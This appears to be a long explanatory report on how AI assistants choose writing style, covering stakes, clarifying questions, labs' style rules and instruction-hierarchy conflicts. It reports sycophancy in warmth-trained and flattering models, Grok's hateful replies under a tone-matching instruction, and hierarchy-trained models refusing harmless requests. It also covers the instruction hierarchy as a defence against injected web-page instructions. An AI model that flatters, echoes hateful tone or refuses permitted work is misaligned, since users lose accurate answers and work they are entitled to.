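Models scored lower when they were simply told to ask questions as needed than when they used the calculation. Across the two games, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored 2.89 with the instruction and 9.07 with the calculation, though the gap for Gemini was small (3.79 against 4.05). But when each question carried a penalty of 0.20, Gemini kept asking questions under the calculation and ended with a negative score, though it would have done best to ask none.

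### What the rule leaves out

The probability *p* is the chance that the user will like the flourish, but the flourish may harm somebody else. A landlord might love a pun in an eviction notice. Suppose the pun does the tenant an expected harm *h* whether or not the landlord likes it. Adding it is then worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* − *h*. If *h* is larger than *b*, adding the pun isn't justified even when the landlord is certain to like it. Asking him doesn't solve this, because he can't speak for the tenant.

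The assistant will also misjudge *p* and *c*, but for the contract this hardly matters. If *c* were really 20 instead of 200, the threshold would be about 0.95, and a *p* of 0.6 would still be far below it. The assistant also can't judge someone's taste precisely enough to tell 0.99 from 0.999, so in practice a threshold of 0.995 means leaving ornament out unless the user has asked for it. In the chat, a small error can reverse the decision, but the loss is also small. If the assistant thinks *p* is 0.6 and it is really 0.45, adding the joke loses 0.1 on average.

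Misjudging the kind of text is a more dangerous mistake. An assistant that treats the babysitter's message as chat will use a threshold of 0.5 for "a spoonful".

The rule also scores plain text at zero. That is right for a flourish, which by definition the task doesn't need, but wrong for a joke in a toast, where leaving it out also does harm. If that harm is 0.8 and *b* and *c* are both 1, the threshold drops from 0.5 to 0.1. Finally, the rule treats each flourish separately. A reader may enjoy one joke about invoices but be tired of them by the tenth, so *p* should fall as a conversation goes on.

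### Whether models register the stakes

A model can adjust to the stakes only if it can distinguish high-stakes text from low-stakes text. Researchers can test this with an *activation probe*, a small classifier that takes as input the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text, called activations. If a simple probe can sort the two kinds of text, the activations contain information about the stakes.

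McKenzie and colleagues trained such probes on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 messages set in high- or low-stakes situations, in casual, over-polite, angry and vulnerable tones. They tested the probes on six other collections, including medical records and chatbot conversations. GPT-4o labelled those texts too, and the researchers dropped the ambiguous ones, so the test was easier than classifying real traffic. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87 percent of the time and with each other 78 percent.

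The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random high-stakes text above a random low-stakes one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probe averaged 0.916, close to the 0.929 from prompting Llama 3.3 70B to classify each text. Another table in the paper lists the prompted model at 0.970, which would make the gap wider. The probe used about a million times less compute because it reuses activations the model has already computed.

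An average like this can hide many missed cases. When both were set to flag only 1 percent of low-stakes texts, the probe caught 43 percent of the high-stakes ones and the best language-model monitor caught 55 percent. If 100 of 10,000 requests were high-stakes, the probe would flag 43 of them, along with 99 low-stakes ones. A product that only switched off jokes in response to a flag could tolerate more false alarms than one that blocked the request, but it would make some harmless texts, such as birthday messages, duller.

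On the synthetic messages, a probe trained on one tone worked about as well on the others, which suggests that the model represents stakes partly separately from how formal or friendly a message sounds. The probe made mistakes on hand-written tests. It rated a question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency". Humour sometimes lowered the score of dangerous content. This mistake is more worrying for style, because an assistant might answer a joking message about a real danger with another joke.

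Later work has taken probes closer to everyday use. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites McKenzie and colleagues as evidence that probes can "reliably detect" high-stakes interactions, which overstates their reliability given the 43 percent figure. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) is more cautious. It describes one case where a detector with a near-perfect score of 0.998 may not have been identifying malicious content, and another where acting on the output of a detector that scored 0.94 could make an agent less successful.

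### Whether they act on the stakes

Detecting stakes with a probe doesn't show that the model adjusts its style to them. McKenzie and colleagues classified texts and didn't examine how the model's own writing changed with the stakes. A probe can also pick up information that the model never uses when it writes.

Experiments on a simpler decision give reason for doubt. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) let models answer a question or decline. A right answer scored 1 point, declining scored 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the penalty stated in the prompt. The algebra is the same as in the flourish rule with *b* = 1, so at a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99 percent confident.

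The models barely reacted to the penalties, answering almost all of the hard questions even when the penalties called for declining most of them. Telling the models to use their confidence to decide made almost no difference. But when the researchers took each model's stated confidence and applied the threshold themselves, the scores of all ten models improved on the hardest test. The scores still averaged below zero, probably because the models were overconfident.

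*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) likewise found that leading models were "penalty-blind" when the prompt stated the penalty for errors. Training with a penalty for wrong answers made models more careful, but separate models each trained on one fixed penalty outperformed a single model trained to adapt to different penalties. An assistant that writes both chat replies and contracts has the harder task of adapting to different stakes.

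These models are fairly old, and declining to answer isn't the same as leaving out a metaphor. Still, an operator would be unwise to write "this is high-stakes" in a system prompt and expect the model to adjust its style. It is safer to decide in advance what style the stakes call for and write "no figurative language in clauses".

### How often models ask

Most research on clarifying questions concerns missing facts and instructions, where asking is more likely to be worthwhile. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten older models on 1,000 factual questions, such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. But when given the questions to answer, they nearly always just answered, and even the models most likely to ask for clarification did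 so on only about 5 percent of the ambiguous ones.

Supplying relevant passages made the models ask questions even less often. If attached documents have the same effect, a model may be less likely to ask a useful question when a user pastes in a whole contract.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models office tasks with missing details and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the first question came about halfway through the work, when an assistant may already have drafted half a document on the wrong assumption.

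A model can ask questions often and still ask many irrelevant ones. In *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (2026), models had to identify a target from a description. Qwen-72B asked questions about 24 percent of items, but only 42 percent of its questions were relevant to the task.

*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these studies and has the newest models. It tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks. The study made each task's goal, context or constraints vague, or removed them. It also varied the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages what it sees. Across the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5 to 10.7 percent of runs with three of the harnesses and 26.6 percent with the fourth. The choice of harness affected the rate more than the choice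 of model did.

Missing constraints caused the most deceptive failures. With full instructions, agents completed 77 percent of tasks and kept to the constraints in 99 percent of runs. When the researchers removed the constraints, agents still completed 77.5 percent of tasks but kept to the constraints in under 5 percent of runs, and no run did both. The researchers estimated that answering the questions agents did ask would have raised the share of runs that did both by only about 3 percentage points.

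The result matters for anyone who asks an assistant to tidy a report and forgets to say that the appendix is off limits, even though it would be unfair to blame the assistant for breaking a rule it never saw. The assistant probably won't ask about such limits, and the finished report will look complete, so the user should state them at the start.

Training can improve a model's judgement about when to ask. In Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), a medium-sized model asked better questions and completed more tasks after being trained to ask for help selectively, and the gains carried over between software engineering and database queries. *When and What to Ask* (2026) also reports better questions and more accurate answers after training against explicit criteria.

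*One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) scores the whole conversation, because rewarding every question would produce an assistant that pesters people. A model earns 1 point for working out what the user meant. It loses some of that point for every word it writes, and is penalized further for asking irrelevant questions or asking again once the meaning is clear. Models that were equally good at finding the right answer differed substantially in how efficiently they found it.

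## What labs tell their models about tone, from casual chat to formal work

An assistant makes most style choices without asking, so its style depends heavily on the defaults its lab has given it. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents on how they want their models to behave. OpenAI's included detailed rules on style until 29 October 2026, when the company deleted most of them. Anthropic's constitution has few such rules, and the company puts its formatting instructions in system prompts instead.

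These documents describe what the labs are aiming for. OpenAI says in the Model Spec that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, so anyone who needs to know how a model writes still has to look at its output.

### OpenAI's style rules up to October 2026

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024 and its eighth version in October 2026, according to *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定 5つの価値で組み替え、人による停止・修正への協力明記* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Style was prominent in the early versions. OpenAI's *sharing the latest model spec*, which introduced the February 2025 version, described the default manner in conversation as "warm, empathetic, and helpful" and listed separate guidance on formatting.

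By October 2025, OpenAI's default tone for its models was that of a colleague who follows ordinary workplace manners. OpenAI discouraged writing so ornate that it distracts from the content, and allowed playfulness where it fitted the context. For example, it wanted a polite, neutral reply to "Hello" and a casual one to "yooooooooo".

In the second example, the greeting is enough to get a casual reply without anyone asking for one, because the style rules were mostly guidelines, which context can override. Only an explicit instruction can override a user-level default, which is the next level up. OpenAI illustrates a guideline with a user who asks the model to speak like a realistic pirate. The request overrides the guideline against swearing, even though the user never mentions swearing.

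OpenAI also explained why it wrote down defaults. When someone asks for code and says nothing else, the assistant could explain each step or just deliver code that runs. A model could in theory work out the better choice from general principles, but OpenAI considered it impractical to do this for every request and thought people would find the results harder to predict.

This approach works well for a greeting, where the assistant only has to write a reply. It is less reliable for "yooooooooo need a payment clause for my invoices". As with the casual request for a will, the slang should affect only the reply. But if context can override the guideline, the assistant may let the slang shape the clause too, and drop the rule against purple prose along with the colleague's tone.

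### The revision of 29 October 2026

The August 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec still had a main section called "Use appropriate style". It covered being warm, using Markdown (simple codes for headings, bold text and lists) and keeping spoken replies short and conversational. 日本時事新聞 reports that these headings are gone. In the new introduction, OpenAI says it deliberately leaves many details of style, personality and interaction unspecified and expects users' preferences to determine them. Context, language and culture should also influence these details, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI réorganise son Model Spec* (2026).

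OpenAI's stated reason for the whole revision, given in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is that more capable models must "exercise good judgment" in situations their instructions don't address. That is a reason to teach judgement, but it doesn't explain why a rule about Markdown had to be removed. The mention of language and culture comes closer to explaining it. A tone that seems friendly in California may seem presumptuous in Osaka, and formatting that looks tidy in a chat window can turn into stray asterisks in an email.

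A new section on context in OpenAI's Model Spec affects tone. Under this section, the model should not treat a one-off request as a lasting preference unless the user says it is one (Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*). For example, if a café owner asks on Monday for a payment reminder in the form of a sea shanty to send to an old friend, the assistant shouldn't write Tuesday's reminder to a corporate customer in the same way.

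OpenAI also wants models to carry over preferences and corrections, so users don't have to repeat them. If the owner says never to call her customers "guests", the correction should last. A comment like "less stiff, please" is harder to interpret, because it could apply to one letter or to all of them. In unclear cases, OpenAI wants the model to state its assumption or ask.

One of the new examples covers a standing request that conflicts with a later one. A user who once asked the model to stop him ordering sweets on impulse now asks for a lava cake. OpenAI considers it a violation if the model either simply places the order or flatly refuses. It prefers a reply that asks whether this is a deliberate exception or he would like to wait a little. The same approach would suit a user who has asked for help keeping her emails short and then requests a two-page one, though a remark alongside the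 finished draft would interrupt her less than a question.

The section on context also covers audience. As Cornelißen describes it, something that fits in a private reply may be out of place in an email, a Slack message or a document. OpenAI gives the example of a user who tells the model she is pregnant and later asks it to draft a message to her colleagues. The draft must not reveal the pregnancy. The example is about privacy, but the same reasoning applies to tone.

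Another new principle is that the model should follow the social and professional norms of the setting. It is part of a wider value, "Act with care", under which the model should consider the people who appear in a piece of work and those who will use or rely on it, as well as the user. A model following this principle would not add a pun to an eviction notice unprompted, even if the landlord loves puns. The principle is a default, so the landlord can presumably still insist on one.

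OpenAI kept a stronger default on objectivity. Users can ask the model to argue for a particular view, but Newsroom America reports that the model should not assume they want this based on a guess about what they would like to hear. If a café owner writes cheerfully about opening a second location, the assistant can reply cheerfully, but it shouldn't take her mood as a sign that she wants to be told her sales forecast is sound.

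Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI cut too much. The deletions included "love humanity" and "be curious", which had their own sections at the user level, a step above guidelines. He objects to OpenAI's calling this a cut to style guidance: "Loving humanity is not a 'style' to then retire." The objection matters less for a payment clause than for a conversation with someone who has just lost a parent, where concern for the person and choice of tone are hard to separate. Mowshowitz also finds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases.

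An operator whose product relied on the colleague's tone can no longer point to a published default for it. But OpenAI has given up its copyright in the Model Spec, so the operator can easily copy the old wording into its own system prompt.

### Anthropic's constitution and system prompts

The constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 describes how Claude should read a request, but does not list tones to use. Claude should work out what the person immediately wants, "neither too literally nor too liberally", as well as the purpose behind the request and the unstated standards the answer should meet.

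Anthropic gives an example of each error. A user who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several to choose from, so giving only one could be too literal. A user who asks for better flow in an essay probably doesn't want the content changed, so rewriting the argument would be too liberal. The models that reversed a student's claim about self-driving cars while fixing grammar were also too liberal, and their mistake was much worse.

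Anthropic illustrates the purpose behind a request with a programmer who wants one bug fixed. The programmer presumably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices but need not fix them. Anthropic's example of an unstated standard is that Claude should not switch to a different programming language. The same idea covers house style, such as the use of "shall" in a contract's existing clauses.

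Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its own Claude apps, which contain its detailed style rules. In the prompt for Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, Anthropic told the model to use the least formatting that would keep an answer clear and to answer simple questions in sentences instead of lists. The model was also told to avoid emoji unless the user had asked for them or just used one, and not to use bullet points when declining a request, since a refusal in prose feels kinder.

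A lab can change a system prompt in an afternoon, whereas changing a habit through training takes much longer. But the system prompts for the Claude apps don't apply when a business uses the model through Anthropic's API. An operator that likes the app's restrained formatting may find that its own product, built on the same model, uses more bullet points, so it has to write its own formatting rules.

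A badly written style rule can do serious damage. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on X. xAI blamed a group of instructions, including one to reflect the tone and context of the post that Grok was answering. When Grok answered hateful posts, its replies were hateful too. An instruction to match the user's tone should therefore limit what the model may match. "Be informal with informal users" is safer than "reflect the tone of the message" because it covers only informality.

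### Detailed rules or judgement

The main argument for detailed rules is that they make a model's behavior predictable. An operator that knows the default is "no emoji" can design its product accordingly. This works only if the model follows the rule and the lab keeps it. OpenAI's models didn't always follow the style rules, and the company has now withdrawn most of them.

Rules are also easier to test than an instruction to use good judgement, because almost any answer can pass as somebody's idea of good judgement. *SpecEval* (2025) split the labs' published guidelines into separate statements, generated prompts to probe each one, and had language models judge the answers. It tested 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements and found gaps in compliance of up to 20 percent.

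The easiest rules to test are often the least important. A short program can count emoji, but it can't detect that "the clock starts ticking when the invoice lands" gives a contract two possible start dates. A grader checking for purple prose might also miss the problem, because the phrase isn't especially ornate.

Obeying a rule can also make a document worse. Claude Opus 4.5's prompt required it to write reports and documents in prose, without bullets or numbered lists, unless the user asked for a list. That improves many reports, but it would spoil an evacuation procedure, where staff need numbered steps and the person requesting it may not think to ask for them.

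One argument for teaching models judgement about tone is that no lab will foresee every text they write. A model that has learned why staff number the steps of an evacuation can apply the same reason to a recipe or a rota. Anthropic adds that training a model on a narrow rule may teach it something broader and worse. For example, a model trained to recommend professional help whenever a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't help, might learn that protecting itself matters more than the user. Similarly, a model trained never to joke in any document might learn that dull writing is always safe, even in a wedding toast.

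Anthropic presents this as a risk, not a measured effect on style. The argument against relying on a model's judgement has more evidence. Models given 500 words of a text to continue still drifted towards their own usual style, and models told the penalty for a wrong answer barely changed how often they answered. If a model tends to fall back on its habits, telling it to use its judgement may only let it follow them more.

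Both labs combine rules with broader values or judgement. OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec*, from March 2026, describes a deliberate combination of background values and "explicit, legible rules", because different parts of a model's behaviour need different handling. Anthropic keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters and relies on judgement for most others. Mowshowitz still sees a clear difference, because OpenAI writes principles and rules of action while Anthropic emphasises character. He thinks the October revision, if anything, widened that difference.

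Whether a flat rule or judgement works better for style depends on how much the right answer varies and what a mistake would do. That favours a flat rule for payment clauses and judgement for greetings, where the right reply varies with the person and the day. On this view, OpenAI mostly deleted the right rules, because those about warmth and conversational manner governed text where a fixed answer is least useful. But the deletions leave payment clauses to general principles about norms and care, so an operator that drafts contracts should write the flat rule itself.

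Operators will find little independent advice on writing such rules. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) offers guidance to the labs because so little exists, and lists eight open problems.

### Casual conversation, where restraint can be the mistake

OpenAI has made ChatGPT's tone both too warm and too cold. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although *SpecEval* notes that the company's own rules prohibited this. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users complained that the new model was cold, with some saying they had lost a companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It then announced that it was making GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question", because users had found it too formal.

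GPT-5's manner would have been fine for a maintenance log. In chat, it took away something that people valued, so plain text had a drawback here, as it did with the toast. The complaints show that some users cared a great deal about a quality that a test of correct answers would miss. They don't show how most users felt, since people who are content with a brisk answer have little reason to post about it. OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

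Selectable personalities are one way to serve both groups. ChatGPT users have been able to choose a base style, such as Friendly, Professional or Quirky, and to adjust warmth and emoji separately. These settings are useful evidence for an assistant deciding whether to add a flourish. A user who has turned emoji up is much more likely to welcome one in a reply, but her setting isn't evidence of whether her bank will welcome one in a letter.

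Most people never change a setting, so the default still matters. OpenAI adjusts it often. The first five changes in this table come from OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, and the last comes from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Change that OpenAI announced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant | More conversational, and better at adapting its tone to the context |
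| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant | A more measured tone, with the most important information first |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer needless caveats and less overly declarative phrasing |
| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant | Fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May | GPT-5.5 Instant | More natural, with fewer overlong or bullet-heavy replies |
| 29 October | GPT-6 | Shorter replies and less flattery |

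The January and February changes came 19 days apart, and one made the model chattier while the other made it more restrained. Most later changes removed a particular irritation. The February and May updates also applied to the API, so the tone of other companies' products could change even if those companies hadn't changed their prompts.

GPT-6 began reaching all tiers of ChatGPT only three weeks before the October change (Moon, 2026, *GPT-6 is coming to all tiers of ChatGPT*). The change made replies shorter and less flattering for people on the Free and Go plans and those using ChatGPT without signing in. On the more expensive Plus and Pro plans, the main GPT-6 model stayed the same. The change affected only the model that ChatGPT can switch to once a subscriber reaches her message limit, so she might notice the tone change partway through a conversation. Anyone comparing ChatGPT's style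 with another assistant's should record which plan they used.

OpenAI made this change on the day it published the revised Model Spec. The company has retired its written style rules but still decides how ChatGPT should sound. It now makes more of those decisions in model updates, which it explains to outsiders in a sentence or two.

Changing a model's default style can also change the effect of instructions that operators wrote for an earlier model. *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that the model writes more concisely by default and that OpenAI advises developers to reconsider prompts that tell it to be concise. An operator may have written "keep it very short" because an earlier model was wordy. With a more concise model, the same instruction could produce a reply that leaves out the apology an angry customer needed.

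The strongest reason for caution about warmth is that training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher trained five models, including GPT-4o, to give warmer replies. They then tested the warm versions and the originals on questions with checkable answers, some of them about medicine or conspiracy theories. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher.

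The warm models were also more likely to agree with a user's false belief, particularly when the user sounded sad. Models trained in a similar way to be cold did not lose accuracy like this, so retraining alone can't explain the result. Standard benchmarks mostly failed to detect the problem, so a lab that relied on them could release a warmer model without noticing that it had become less accurate.

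The experiment used models that are now old, and it changed them by training. A personality setting that only adds instructions to the prompt may do less harm. Even with this result, a reply can be both kind and accurate, as when a person says "I'm so sorry, that sounds frightening" and then correctly explains that antibiotics won't cure a virus. The models seem to have learned to be agreeable as well as kind, perhaps because the two often go together in human conversation.

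An operator that offers a warm personality should therefore test its accuracy with that setting on, and include messages from users who are upset and mistaken. A worried father who writes "I feel awful, I gave Ella a tablespoon, that's the same as 5 ml, right?" may well want comfort, but he also needs to hear that it was about 15 ml and he should call a pharmacist or poison line now.

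## Settling conflicts between style instructions

An operator that gives its assistant a warm or playful personality can't foresee everything people will ask it to write, so the system prompt will eventually call for one style and a user's request for another. The *instruction hierarchy* is the order of priority among instructions from different sources when they conflict.

### How the hierarchy began

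*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, proposed ranking instructions by their source to solve a security problem. Models often gave an instruction on a web page as much weight as one from the operator, the business that had built the product. The paper ranked the operator's instructions first, the user's second, and text from third parties, such as search results, last.

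Under this ranking, a model should still follow a user's instruction if it fits the operator's. Wallace and colleagues call a lower-ranking instruction of this kind *aligned*. In their example, a bot that sells cars should switch to Spanish when a customer asks, because it can sell cars in Spanish. It should not follow an instruction to become a gardening helper, which is *misaligned*. Requests unrelated to cars, such as explaining a physics equation, are also misaligned.

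The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to treat aligned and misaligned instructions differently. For aligned instructions, they split requests such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into pieces and placed them at different levels, so that the operator might ask for a poem and the user for Spanish. The model learned to write the poem it would have written for the whole request. For misaligned instructions, it learned to answer as if it had never seen them. The trained model was much harder to manipulate, but it sometimes ignored or refused harmless requests.

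The poem example is usually a better guide to questions of style than the gardening helper example. An operator's "be friendly" and a user's "keep it short" are compatible, so the assistant should combine them before considering which ranks higher.

### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's Model Spec has a longer ranking, called the chain of command. The levels in this table come from the 2025 version, and the examples are invented. Mowshowitz found the chain "fundamentally unchanged" after the October 2026 revision.

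| Level | Source | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Root | Rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override | Rarely about style |
| System | OpenAI's other rules and its own messages to the model | "Keep spoken replies short" |
| Developer | The operator | "Be playful" |
| User | The person making the request | "Make this formal" |
| Guideline | Weak defaults that context can override | A conversational tone |
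| No authority | Quoted text, search results, the assistant's own earlier messages | A line in a pasted contract |

Under the 2025 rules, the model first gathers every instruction that might apply to the request and gives each one the level of its source. It then drops any instruction that conflicts with a higher-level one, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. An instruction can conflict with the intent behind a higher-level one as well as with its wording.

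In one OpenAI example, a user asks a recipe app's assistant for the latest sports news. The operator never mentioned sport, but OpenAI prefers that the assistant politely refuse and offer cooking tips, because the request goes against the spirit of the operator's prompt. In another, the operator tells a maths tutor not to reveal solutions, and a student demands one. OpenAI's preferred reply begins "Let's solve it step by step together" and asks the student for the first equation. This follows the operator's rule and gives the student as much of what he asked for as the rule allows.

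Mowshowitz reports that the new version contains more guidance on following both the letter and the spirit of instructions. If a request is ambiguous, the model should cover the possible meanings where it can. But it should not treat its prediction of what someone would decide as a decision they have already made. The same caution applies to operators' instructions.

Models may not have learned all these distinctions equally well. According to *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), no published method trains a hierarchy of more than three or four levels. OpenAI may have an unpublished method that does.

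### A procedure for style

The chain of command ranks instructions by who gave them. A style instruction also has a scope, the text it applies to, and a single answer can contain several texts. An assistant can account for both rank and scope in four steps.

1. Collect the instructions about style from the system prompt, the conversation and the user's saved preferences.
2. Divide the answer into its separate texts, such as a reply and a document. For each text, drop the instructions that don't apply to it.
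3. If a text can't satisfy two of the remaining instructions at once, follow the one from the higher source. If both have the same source, follow the later one.
4. Fill any gaps from the house style, and then from the lab's defaults.

The second step has to come before the third. House style has no authority of its own, so an assistant that went straight to the ranking would always follow an operator's explicit "be playful" over house style, even in a contract.

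House style takes precedence over a lab's defaults because it is specific to the document being written, while the defaults are meant for every document. Stronger defaults, such as OpenAI's on objectivity, are an exception, so a folder of one-sided briefings wouldn't justify writing another one-sided briefing.

### A playful assistant and a contract clause

Suppose an operator runs an invoicing app for freelancers. Its system prompt reads, "You are Penny. Be playful and use puns. Use British spelling." A photographer pastes in her standard contract and asks for a clause making each invoice due 30 days after its date. She has saved a preference for emoji.

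| Instruction or evidence | Source | Penny's reply | The clause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Be playful and use puns | Operator | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Use British spelling | Operator | Applies | Applies |
| Use emoji | User's saved preferences | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Write a contract clause | User | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| "Shall" for every duty | House style of the contract | Doesn't apply | Fills a gap |

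Penny might begin with "Here's the least funny sentence I'll write today" and a camera emoji, then put the clause on its own line: "The Client shall pay each invoice within 30 days after the invoice date." Penny can go back to puns after the clause.

Here the assistant uses the operator's voice in the conversation and follows the conventions of contracts in the clause, so no instruction overrides another. But the assistant had to infer that the operator's instruction didn't cover the clause, and it should check that inference against what the operator probably wanted.

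One way to check is to imagine showing the operator the finished answer. The operator presumably chose a playful voice to make dull paperwork more pleasant, and would hardly think a jokey reply with a plain clause in it disobeyed that instruction. It would have more reason to complain if Penny wrote "the clock starts ticking when the invoice lands" and the photographer ended up arguing with a client about which day that was.

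The same check gives a different answer for other products. If the app writes mock contracts in which children promise to walk the dog, the puns belong in the clauses. An operator might also write, "Use this voice in everything, including documents." The voice applies to contracts in that case, because the operator's instruction takes priority over an unstated convention. Penny could then give the clause a playful heading, keep the sentence that creates the duty precise, and point out the heading so the photographer can change it.

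The check is also easy to misuse. If the assistant drops the puns from the reply as well because it thinks a serious business shouldn't use them, it has replaced the operator's decision with its own taste.

Sometimes both instructions apply to the same text. *Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions an operator whose assistant writes concise emails and a user who asks for a detailed project update. The assistant can't drop either instruction as inapplicable, because both concern the email, but it may satisfy both by including every detail the update needs and cutting the padding.

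Format instructions can leave less room for compromise. Some operators need every answer in JSON, a strict data format, because another program will read it. If a user asks for ordinary prose, the assistant should still follow the operator's instruction, since prose could make the program fail.

### Whether models follow the higher source

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested conflicts that are mostly about style. They wrote 41 pairs of opposed instructions on formatting, wording, tone and similar matters. One pair asked for a formal or a casual tone, another for emoji or none, and another for repeated key words or varied ones. Eight models carried out 50 tasks, such as explaining photosynthesis, under four conditions:

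- one instruction in the system prompt, with nothing opposing it
- one instruction in the user's message, with nothing opposing it
- one instruction in the system prompt and the opposite one in the user's message
- both instructions in the user's message

The researchers ran every pair in both directions, so the system prompt asked for a formal tone in half the trials and a casual tone in the other half. When the system prompt and the user's message gave opposite instructions, they also combined five phrasings of the first with five of the second. Each model received 114,800 prompts in total, and software checked the responses.

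Every model complied at least 94 percent of the time when instructions didn't conflict. When they did, the share of responses that followed the system prompt ranged from 10 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to 96 percent for the best model. Since all the models could follow the instructions, this gap came from differences in which instruction took priority.

That share doesn't show whether a model gives the system prompt any special weight. A model might follow the operator's instruction because it comes first, or because it would have used a formal tone anyway. The researchers therefore calculated the *System Authority Delta*, which is the share of responses that followed the system prompt under plain phrasing minus the share that followed the same instruction when it came first in a user message containing both instructions.

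Suppose a model follows "be formal" in 70 percent of conflicts when that instruction is in the system prompt, and in 50 percent when the user's message contains both instructions. The delta is 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20, so the model was more likely to follow the instruction in the system prompt. If the second figure were 85 percent, the delta would be 0.70 − 0.85 = −0.15, and the model would have been more likely to follow the instruction in the user's message.

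The table gives the real deltas, with the share of responses under conflict that remarked on the contradiction.

| Model | System Authority Delta | Remarked on the conflict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.45 | 4.1% |
| gpt-oss-20b | +0.20 | 0.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +0.19 | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.02 | 34.3% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | −0.03 | 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.15 | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.26 | 6.3% |
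| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.29 | 5.9% |

Only three of the eight models clearly treated the system prompt as a source of authority. Within Google's Gemma 4 family the effect grew with size, but the largest model in the test, Llama 3.3 70B, had one of the lowest deltas. Gemma 3 has no separate system prompt, so it receives the operator's text as part of the user's message, which may explain its near-zero delta. Gemma 3's responses also mentioned the contradiction most often, so a model can evidently detect a conflict without resolving it in the operator's favour.

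Some models complied more when the system prompt included a statement that it took absolute priority. Compliance rose by 27 percentage points for gpt-oss-20b but hardly changed for Llama 3.1 8B. The range of 10 to 96 percent includes results for user messages phrased to override the operator, so it may understate how well models handle an ordinary request for a different tone.

The software measured formality mainly by contractions, such as "I'd" versus "I would", so a clause full of puns would count as formal if it had no contractions. The researchers revised 19 of their 41 checks after reading responses, but even then the check for present tense passed a response written in the future tense.

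Balp-Straffon and colleagues also applied probes, like those that detect high-stakes text, to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Just before the answer began, a probe predicted which instruction the model would follow with 97 percent accuracy. A classifier given only the pair of instructions, their phrasing and which one was in the system prompt reached 80 percent. So the activations contained information about the outcome that those features did not.

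To try to change the outcome, the researchers then averaged the directions that four probes had learned, one per conflict, and added the result to the model's activations as it wrote. Among responses that were still coherent, the share that followed the system prompt rose from 13 to 53 percent. A different direction, which separated the two outcomes better, raised it only to 16 percent. The intervention also distorted some answers. A request for tips on saving money produced a list of things the reader would not be able to do, such as cook meals from scratch or find bargains.

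In Qwen2.5 7B and gpt-oss-20b, probes trained on one category of conflict did little or no better than chance on the others. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a model that follows the system prompt on bullet points will also follow it on tone.

### Older and newer models

All eight of those models have open weights and at most 70 billion parameters, and three date from 2024. Geng and colleagues tested six models, including older commercial ones such as GPT-4o, on 1,200 combinations of a task and a pair of opposed instructions. The models followed single instructions 75 to 91 percent of the time. When the instructions conflicted, their average compliance with the system prompt ranged from 10 to 46 percent.

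Geng and colleagues also recorded how often a response satisfied neither instruction, for example by mixing French and English when one instruction required French and the other English. In the basic set-up, GPT-4o remarked on the conflict in 12 percent of responses, and about half of those satisfied neither instruction. A half-playful clause would fail the photographer in the same way, since it would be neither funny nor safe.

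Telling GPT-4o that it must always follow the system prompt's constraint raised its compliance from 47 to 64 percent with short prompts, but only from 36 to 41 percent with longer, more realistic ones.

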